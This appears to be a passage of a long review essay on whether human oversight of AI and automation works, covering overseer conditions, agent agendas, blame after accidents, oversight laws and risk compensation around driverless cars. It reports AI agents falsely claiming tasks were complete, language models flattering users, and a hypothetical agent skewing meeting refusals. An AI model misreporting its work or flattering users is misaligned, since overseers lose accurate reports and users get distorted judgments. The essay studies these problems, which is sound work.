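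Neither position guarantees that an overseer can do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers are effective only if they have the power to affect what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

Causal power means being able to change the outcome. If the doctor's stop button doesn't work, or the hospital ignores her objections by default, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Lack of choice may also change how overseers see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-crash experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

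Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The doctor needs to know about the rare bleed the software misses, but she doesn't need to understand every calculation it makes. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can the boredom of watching a system that rarely fails. Sterz and colleagues treat that boredom as a matter of job design as well as character.

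A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. If managers also judge a doctor by how quickly she frees beds, she has a reason to approve doubtful discharges. Requiring her to explain her decisions might make her more attentive, but if she has to file a report only when she overrules the software, she may stop overruling it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. So if the hospital has not given the doctor enough power, knowledge and control to prevent a wrongful discharge, it can't fairly hold her responsible for one.

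Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on these conditions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a broader framework that came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This test is stricter than a list of qualifications, because a doctor could have everything she seems to need and still miss the errors. Experiments on how often overseers succeed give mixed results.

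The framework divides the doctor's work into monitoring and intervention. To monitor well, she must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is possible at the time. For example, she cannot rely on a second scan if the scanner is booked until morning.

Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers. This would help in the invented hospital, where ten missed bleeds a year among walk-in patients is less than one a month, spread over many shifts, so no doctor on duty would see a pattern. Someone who reviews the software's results across thousands of patients could find it and have the developer retrain the system. A compliance officer, who enforces rules and contracts, could use patients' complaints to demand the same. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring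 system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other, so extra layers help only if each person knows which part is theirs.

### Setting the conditions in advance

An overseer can check a discharge because it is a single decision. AI agents plan and carry out long series of actions towards a goal, so they give an overseer few decisions that can be checked this way. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She might as well write the replies herself if she has to approve each one, but if she only reviews overall patterns afterwards, she will notice mistakes too late.

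The harm may also be impossible to see in any single action. Suppose an AI agent declines several of a research leader's meetings over a week, each for a sensible reason, such as a full slot. Most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader might have approved each refusal, but she would never have agreed to the pattern, because she considers supervising students one of her main duties.

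Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge set out a "normative agenda" before an AI agent starts work. It states the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules give no clear answer, and when it must hand a decision back to that person. A hospital could write one for an agent that follows up discharged patients to find those who are getting worse. The agent could book scans but not change medicines, and it would give extra weight to a patient's living alone. It would call a nurse if a patient reported vomiting or failed to answer twice.

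Afterwards, the person in charge reads what the agent did, finds what the agenda left out and revises the agenda. For Baum and Laux, this chance to revise distinguishes anticipatory oversight from ordinary design. Setting a rule before release counts as oversight, rather than design alone, only if a person can later inspect the system's behaviour and change the rule.

Writing the agenda also makes a person accountable. Baum and colleagues hold that she owes an explanation for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she did everything properly and deserves no blame. If the agent ignored a sound agenda because the agent was built with a fault, the provider must answer for the harm.

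The proposal depends on agents following their instructions and leaving a truthful record. Baum and colleagues cite a live test that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't. A research leader who inspected only the agents' own reports would have missed the unfinished work. Baum and colleagues say a high-risk deployment should wait if the agent can't meet the conditions for this kind of oversight. They also admit that a person without support may lack the time and attention for regular inspection, and that agendas and logs can become paperwork that creates an illusion of control.

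### The people around the overseer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the relationship between one person and one machine. Drawing on research in fields including radiology and policing, she treats expertise as something professionals produce by working with others. A doctor, for example, learns to recognize doubtful scans partly by arguing about them with colleagues.

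Banks expects AI to reduce these conversations, because a precise risk score looks certain and the doctor may not ask anyone else. She also cites a finding that leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred the models that agreed with them. She infers that professionals who rely on such systems may become less willing to hear criticism. Her inference goes somewhat beyond the finding, which concerns conversations with chatbots and does not measure how well doctors oversee scan-reading software.

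Banks's point about developers is less speculative. In the invented hospital, the engineers knew about the rare bleed and the doctors didn't, and they could have closed that gap by talking. She also includes relationships with the people whom decisions affect. A patient who comes back the next day with a worse headache has information missing from the software's record of a successful discharge, but the hospital learns from it only if someone connects the two visits.

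### When the machine is better

This effort could make patients less safe. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that developers often build a system to avoid human mistakes, and then the people who make those mistakes oversee it. Suppose the software gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong. A doctor reviews them all and corrects half of the errors, but she also overturns 3% of the 9,900 correct decisions. Her review raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 347. To do more good than harm, she would have to overturn fewer than about one in 200 of the correct ones.

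That count treats all mistakes alike, but keeping a healthy man overnight usually does much less damage than sending home a man with a bleed. The hospital could let the doctor keep patients the software would discharge, but not discharge patients it would keep. Any mistake she made by overruling the software would then be the less dangerous kind, at least while there were beds to spare.

Baum and Laux point out that a car's automatic emergency braking acts too fast for anyone to correct. A person can still adjust its sensitivity or the distance at which it reacts, perhaps within legal limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise reject the claim by some critics of autonomous weapons that control always requires a human decision shortly before each attack. If driverless cars deal badly with cyclists, a city could keep control by giving the cars separate lanes.

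Defenders of human control can therefore let the machine make the individual decisions it makes better than people do, while keeping authority over the system's purpose and limits and the power to shut it down. The hospital's doctors might require that nobody on blood-thinning medicine goes home without seeing one of them. Kandikatla and Radeljić call authority over a system's objectives "human-in-command". In their clinical-trial example, however, a researcher still approves or rejects the software's recommendations, which brings back the delay and the extra errors.

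The choice of purpose is the part of a safety decision that is hardest to hand over to software on the grounds that it performs better. Software may read scans better than any doctor, but choosing its best setting requires deciding how many unnecessary nights in hospital are worth accepting to prevent one missed bleed. If the answer is 50, the software should discharge more people than if the answer is 500. The software can calculate the consequences of each choice, but an accuracy score can't show that it has chosen the right number.

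On this view, the man with the headache can learn who set the rule and why, and can demand that they defend it, but nobody considered his case before he went home. People who think he was entitled to a doctor's judgment will not accept a well-made rule as a substitute, but those who mainly want somebody to be able to prevent and explain such harms may accept it, provided that person can really change the rule.

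Control at this higher level can also fail. Chin and colleagues argue that staying in control requires being able to change goals after setting them, and having enough capacity to deal with obstacles. A hospital that suspends its scan-reading software, for example, needs doctors to read the scans that night. If suspending the software meant closing the emergency department, Sterz and colleagues would still count it as a real option, but few managers would do it over a suspected fault.

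## The case that assigning a human overseer often protects the institution and not the public

Providing what defenders of human control say an overseer needs is expensive, and an institution can avoid most of that expense by appointing an overseer without the necessary support. In the hypothetical hospital, a doctor's name would still appear on every discharge form. Inspectors would see a supervised system, and if a man with a brain bleed were sent home on the software's recommendation, managers could point to the doctor who had approved the discharge.

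People who take the third position think that assigning a human overseer often protects the institution and not the public, and that some laws encourage this. They want developers, deployers and regulators to be responsible for safety, because these organisations decide how an AI system works and the overseer usually doesn't.

### What automation leaves for the operator

The reasons an overseer may be unable to do the job are older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) identified them in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what people would expect.

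Her account begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. The designer also can't remove operators completely, because they must still do the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary mixture, with little support for any of them, and usually include watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

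Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to take over the monitoring, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

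She argues that even an alert operator would face "an impossible task". The computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check them as they happen. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. But engineers installed the computer because they thought human judgment was not good enough for the job, so the operator has no firm ground for overruling it.

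Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for years may be a beginner again. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, which take more skill than ordinary operation. The first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors never had that experience.

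Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the most spending on operator training. She suggested a period of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. She thought the response had to be automatic and reliable when a failure would happen too fast for a person to react. She argued that engineers should not build a plant if they could not achieve this and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

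That last recommendation gives the duty to the designer. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her criticism to the usual remedies, including training and written procedures, which they think can also make the problem they are meant to solve worse.

Bainbridge's description of monitoring automation as an "impossible task" fits hospitals less well. A plant operator often knows only what the instruments show, but a doctor who has time to visit the bedside can talk to the patient and notice slurred speech. She can then catch some errors without repeating the software's calculation. But Bainbridge also noted that the public will not accept some high-risk systems without a human component, which gives an institution a reason to employ an overseer whether or not the overseer can catch any errors.

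### Blame after an accident

Aviation shows how a human overseer can be held responsible when something goes wrong. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the history of autopilot and cruise control and found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines replaced human action. American federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over it. Courts have consistently upheld this, although software now does much of the flying.

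*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the plane without the computer preventing a stall. One pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Another tried to correct him, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

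The wings then met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on this model, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor more than they fly. The official French report listed several causes, including training and feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

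Elish partly explains this by how autopilots are certified. Under the standards she describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

She makes a similar argument about the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, but no instrument showed them the level directly. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began. Even so, the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

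Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer, so her argument gives no reason to remove the autopilot. She objects to explanations that stop at the last person to touch the controls. Her own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

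Her cases show that the pattern exists, but she chose them to illustrate it, so they can't establish how common it is. They also concern public blame more than legal liability. She expected the pattern to recur with automated cars, and after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, attention soon turned to the test driver. In MIT Technology Review, she urged regulators to ask whether a system's design sets its human operators up to fail.

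### Laws that require an overseer

Governments often offer human oversight as the safeguard that makes an algorithm acceptable. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance, vendors' manuals and court rulings. He sorted them into three groups.

Twenty rules restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. An agency can try to avoid such a rule by adding a person who approves whatever the machine recommends, although Britain's data protection regulator has said that automatic approval does not count as human involvement.

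Another fourteen rely on officials' freedom to overrule the machine, which can make matters worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. The remaining seven require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They suggest that overseers should understand the algorithm, but some experiments have found that explanations make people trust wrong advice more.

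Green's second objection is that a promise of oversight makes officials and the public accept algorithms they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the software's accuracy and fairness, but let judges consult it when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and all the court's doubts apply when it does.

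His clearest example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief called the investigation sloppy, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

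A detective using such a tool has good reason to check its matches, so the discipline may have been fair. But the chief had chosen to give detectives a tool that was nearly always wrong, and disciplining them did not address that choice. Green would still hold operators accountable when it is reasonable to expect them to provide the oversight in their job description.

### Proof before use

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight to replace the general rule that a human must oversee the algorithm. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify the plan in writing.

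The agency first has to show that the algorithm is fit for the decision. He would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software became. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it has proved in open and rigorous tests, and on how much the decision calls for judgment about individual circumstances. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions mostly or entirely by itself, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of judgment. In mixed cases, people should decide, with help from the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

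If the plan includes an overseer, the agency must also show that the oversight works. It would begin with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, and then test the professionals who would do the job. After launch, it would keep records of, for example, whether officials overrule the software more often for one racial group than another.

The public, or a body that answers to it, must then approve the justification. Green takes one model from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments.

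Under this scheme, the hypothetical hospital would have to show that doctors working at night, with their usual number of patients, catch a useful share of the bleeds the software misses. Having a doctor on duty would not be enough. This test is demanding. A small agency may be unable to run experiments, and laboratory results may not show how well doctors perform on a night shift. Delay also hurts people if the algorithm would have done better than the staff. Still, the scheme is compatible with the first position, because it would let a well-tested machine make routine decisions without a token supervisor.

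### Humanwashing and fictional oversight

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. They think companies and commentators use the phrase to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, gave companies a reason to say their systems included a human, because it left out systems in which a human played a role.

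Wilson and colleagues also object to the image of a loop. A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, because its sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back to its motors. Software that scores a loan application has no such return path. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports the answer. If the person has no evident effect, they would treat the claim of human oversight as probable humanwashing.

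That test identifies empty marketing, but an oversight arrangement can be empty even when everyone involved is sincere. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer exists but cannot in practice exercise independent judgment.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who reviews 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The book argues that European law already holds the organisation accountable, whatever the reviewer approves, and that the organisation should correct faulty reasoning before a proposal reaches the reviewer. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the agent's reviewer.

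*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI safety research more broadly, arguing that common methods, such as improving a model's test scores or asking users to monitor it, pass responsibility for safety to front-line developers and customers. Accident researchers, by contrast, have long treated safety as a property of a whole organisation and its equipment, since accidents can happen even when every part works as designed.

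### Users who must also be overseers

Ordinary users of AI agents now have this job. Someone who uses an agent to tidy up years of files might get one permission request after another and have to decide whether each command is safe. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents put people in the role of both user and overseer without giving them the means to do both.

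A user supervising an AI agent properly would have to follow its plan, its reasoning, the tools it chose and the results, which appear faster than she can read. Repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Her position is in one way worse than that of Bainbridge's operator, whose job was supervision, because she wants the task finished and every careful check delays it.

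Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent get less practice at the work, so they become worse at judging it. They also raise the risk of a feedback loop, though they do not measure it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training may favour agents that produce smooth summaries over ones that invite scrutiny.

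Its remedies are duties for developers and deployers, and they fall into six groups.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Useful friction | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Monitoring of the oversight | The deployer plants known errors and counts how many the overseer catches |
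| Training | Staff regularly do the work without AI |
| Workload | Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody approves work from which they benefit |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures, such as planted errors, would make operators distrust the machine. Telling overseers that some errors are deliberate might reduce this problem, since a caught error would then be weaker evidence that the machine is unreliable.

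Mitchell and colleagues also reject the view that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Some of their evidence is thin, including users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

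Others rely on better explanations and activity logs. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these help, but argue that a tired person may not read them and that no screen design makes up for an overly long shift. Still others expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this yet and that training on users' preferences can't be relied on to produce such AI, because users tend to prefer agreeable and confident answers.

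### A flawed check or none

Defenders of human control can accept much of this criticism and still keep the overseer. A doctor who catches three of every ten missed bleeds fails seven patients, but she still helps three who would otherwise have been sent home. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screening reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. He also thinks better design could improve oversight somewhat, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

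Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies that suggests a human check is most likely to help where the AI is no better than the person. Combining the two improved accuracy in those cases but reduced it where the AI was better. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that overseers without training or authority could be worse than having no overseer, because they give a system a false appearance of legitimacy.

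Both sides can be right about the same system, because defenders compare it with the algorithm alone and critics compare it with the staff it replaced. Suppose an agency's staff wrongly refuse 400 of every 10,000 benefit claims. A new algorithm would wrongly refuse 600, and adding human reviewers would reduce that to 500. Defenders can say the reviewers prevent 100 wrong refusals. Critics can say the agency would never have won approval for the algorithm without promising reviewers, so the promise led to 100 more wrong refusals than before.

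A trial could settle part of the dispute by randomly assigning cases to staff alone, to the algorithm alone, or to the algorithm with overseers under their normal workload. Researchers would have to count both the errors overseers caught and the correct decisions they overturned. Outside a trial, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring review time, how often reviewers overrule the algorithm or escalate a case, and how many planted errors they detect. Planted errors help distinguish reviewers who approve nearly everything because the algorithm is rarely wrong from those who have stopped checking.

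Such results would show whether overseers protect the public, but not whether they also shield the institution. To find that out, researchers could compare agencies that had to prove their oversight worked with similar agencies that only had to name a reviewer, and see which rejected or repaired more faulty systems. They could also examine a full set of accidents, including those that never made the news, and record whom the institution disciplined, whether that person could have prevented the harm, and whether anyone changed the system afterwards.

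## Whether people take less care once a machine protects them

A machine that makes a task safer can also make people less careful. A driver who trusts her car to brake may look at her phone, and a pedestrian who trusts a robotaxi to stop may not wait for a gap in the traffic. The case for handing safety decisions to machines depends on this effect being small, because enough carelessness would cancel the benefit. The effect also matters to the case for keeping a human in control, since that human may stop paying attention.

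### Two kinds of moral hazard

*On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a 2020 paper by the NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner, applied moral hazard to machines that make safety decisions. Moral hazard is carelessness about losses that others will bear, and the paper described two forms of it.

In one form of moral hazard, the owner of a system shifts risk to another party by withholding what it knows. Morris and colleagues give the example of a student who buys an autonomous drone to film his marching band in a parade. The seller assures him that it is safe and doesn't mention that it routinely loses navigation and contact. During the parade the drone loses both and lands on a flute player's head. If the seller had disclosed the defects and sold the drone "as is", the flute player would be no safer, but Morris and colleagues would not call the case moral hazard, because the seller would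 have promised no protection.

Morris and colleagues think policy and liability can often deal with this form. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) suggests that the effect of the rules depends on whom they bind. It models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the technology less safe, while suitable standards for both improve safety and performance.

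People can also shift risk to a machine by trusting it. Someone crossing a busy New York street knows that drivers may be distracted, so he takes care. If the cars are autonomous and programmed to avoid people, he may walk out in front of them, and later he may jump out to test them. Morris and colleagues also cite a driver in Chandler, Arizona, who admitted to driving illegally around a Waymo car when it waited too long at an intersection.

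Riskier behaviour in response to a safety measure, like the pedestrian's, is usually called risk compensation. It differs from moral hazard in insurance because the pedestrian still bears the harm himself if the car doesn't stop. He just thinks an accident has become less likely, and he at least has a strong reason to judge that risk correctly. The driver in Chandler had less reason, because part of the danger fell on other people.

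Morris and colleagues call their paper speculative. Their drone and pedestrian examples are invented and the Chandler case is an anecdote, so these cases show how people might become careless but not how often this happens.

### How much carelessness would cancel the gain

Suppose people get into *N* dangerous situations a year, and without the machine a fraction *p* of them end in an accident. That makes *Np* accidents. If the machine prevents a share *d* of them, *Np*(1 − *d*) remain. Now suppose people become less careful and get into *k* times as many dangerous situations. The number of accidents becomes *kNp*(1 − *d*), and the gain disappears when this equals the original *Np*:

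*k* = 1/(1 − *d*).

If the machine prevents 80% of accidents, dangerous situations would have to increase fivefold to cancel the benefit. If it prevents 12%, about what driver assistance achieved in Texas, an increase of about 14% would be enough. A small change in behaviour therefore matters much more when the safety measure is modest. Ten per cent more dangerous situations would reduce an 80% benefit to 78%, but a 12% benefit to about 3%.

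The formula holds only if the machine handles the new situations as well as the old ones, and it may not. A pedestrian who steps out two metres in front of a moving car may leave it no room to stop, however good its software. If carelessness produces harder situations, *d* falls as *k* rises, and people reach the break-even point sooner.

Crash counts from real traffic measure the combined effect, *k*(1 − *d*), because the people in that traffic have already responded to the machine. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes already includes any change in how careful other road users are around its cars, so subtracting an allowance for carelessness would count it twice. The Texas result also includes people's response, so behaviour would have to get 14% worse than it already was to cancel the benefit.

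A simulation that replays a past crash with new software leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged, so it estimates only *d*. A laboratory study can measure behaviour, but its participants know that nothing will hit them, so they may take risks they would avoid on a street.

Real crash counts have gaps too. People may grow bolder over several years, and an early count would miss that. They may also carry habits from robotaxis over to human drivers. If a pedestrian gets used to stepping out in front of robotaxis and is then hit doing the same in front of a human driver, the crash is counted against the human driver and makes robotaxis look better by comparison.

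### What happened with earlier safety measures

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for risk compensation in 1975, in a study of safety devices that American law required in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, so a 20% increase in dangerous situations would have cancelled the gain. Peltzman concluded that drivers had cancelled virtually all of the gain. His figures over time also suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians were dying.

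Gerald Wilde's 1982 theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises this work and cites a similar pattern in youth ice hockey, where helmet rules were associated with more aggressive play. It describes the offset Peltzman found as partial, which fits later evidence better than it fits his own conclusion.

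*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) cites a series of studies in which cars with crash-avoidance systems had significantly fewer crashes than cars without them. This held for systems that warned the driver, intervened or helped the driver see at night. Drivers may have compensated by taking somewhat less care, but not enough to bring their risk back to its old level.

One possible reason is that a driver can adapt only to what she notices. An emergency brake that acts once a year gives her little to adapt to, but when a system steers for an hour at a time, she constantly notices that she could be doing something else.

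### Drivers who stop watching

Reagan and colleagues tested what drivers do with that kind of system. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They lent each of 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system controls speed and keeps the car in its lane, but the driver must watch the road and hold the wheel. Analysts coded video of about 139 hours of motorway driving, noting when drivers did things such as using a phone or the car's controls, eating or grooming themselves.

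Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the percentage of driving time each group spent distracted.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
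| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and later more distracted. This is weak evidence of growing complacency, because the later figures come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks and was distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes. In group A, the increase was not statistically significant.

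Group C used the system for almost 26 hours, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They were frequent motorway drivers, and *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this exposure may explain why they disengaged so early. In training, researchers told groups A and B mainly about the system's limits and group C mainly about its benefits. The study can't separate the effect of that message from the effects of the software and the drivers' habits, but the message would be worth testing by itself.

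A much-quoted figure from this research should be treated with caution. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that drivers became more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, but the institute later found errors in the video coding and changed the figure to 17. In the 2024 report, group A's odds of taking both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks were 17 times those for driving by hand and about 10 times those for Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. Both estimates are very imprecise, and group B's drivers almost never let go of the wheel.

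IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a second study, which followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which those reminders escalated into stronger warnings fell by 64%.

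Escalations fell because the drivers had learned how quickly they had to nudge the wheel, and around the alerts they looked away from the road more often than before. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were paying more attention.

Neither study measured crashes. IIHS has found that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars adds no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. This may be because automatic steering prevents few accidents, or because it prevents some while distracted drivers cause others. In either case, *k*(1 − *d*) in the formula is close to 1.

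Police reports are a poor way to find out whether drivers take less care, because they undercount phone use before crashes. According to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), safe-driving apps recorded phone use in the half-minute before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, while police reports recorded it in less than 1% of the same crashes.

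How careless drivers become also depends on how the system is designed. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that let them share the steering were more willing to take an active role in difficult situations than drivers used to systems that switch off when the driver steers.

### Other people around driverless cars

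The people who might become careless around a driverless car are mostly outside it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings of real traffic made by Waymo's cars. It compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 cases of one cutting in front of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Among cars at similar speeds, the gap was still about 1.7 metres shorter in front of the Waymo.

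Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may exploit the Waymo because they know it will give way, or they may have correctly judged that cutting in front of it is less dangerous. The shortest gaps point towards the second explanation, since 9.1% of drivers left less than 5 metres in front of the Waymo, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers. The cars that cut in front of Waymos had a higher relative speed, which Alhuraish and colleagues take as evidence of exploitation. But a car that is moving faster than the one behind it is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous.

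A simpler explanation is that Waymo's cars keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may create room for cut-ins that would not otherwise happen. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out with their data. Passengers do notice the cut-ins. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), someone who had used robotaxis in Wuhan complained that they constantly braked hard as other cars changed lanes or overtook.

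Results for pedestrians are mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of driverless cars than in front of human drivers. In *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026) studied behavior rather than intentions by watching people cross a virtual road. They sorted the sessions by how close the pedestrian came to a collision. In Newcastle, 43% of sessions with driverless cars fell into the two riskiest categories by one of two measures, compared with 28% of sessions with human drivers. They found no distinguishable difference in Toronto.

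Al-Haideri and colleagues suggest that the Newcastle participants may have misread the driverless cars or felt unsure of them. If so, the extra risk came from confusion, and telling people to trust the cars less would not remove it.

On real streets, Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% below the human benchmark, so any extra boldness by pedestrians has not come close to cancelling the benefit so far. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate analysis by IIHS researchers, found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The smaller reduction could reflect careless drivers behind the Waymos, or just that a car can do little about the driver behind it.

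### Checking what an AI produces

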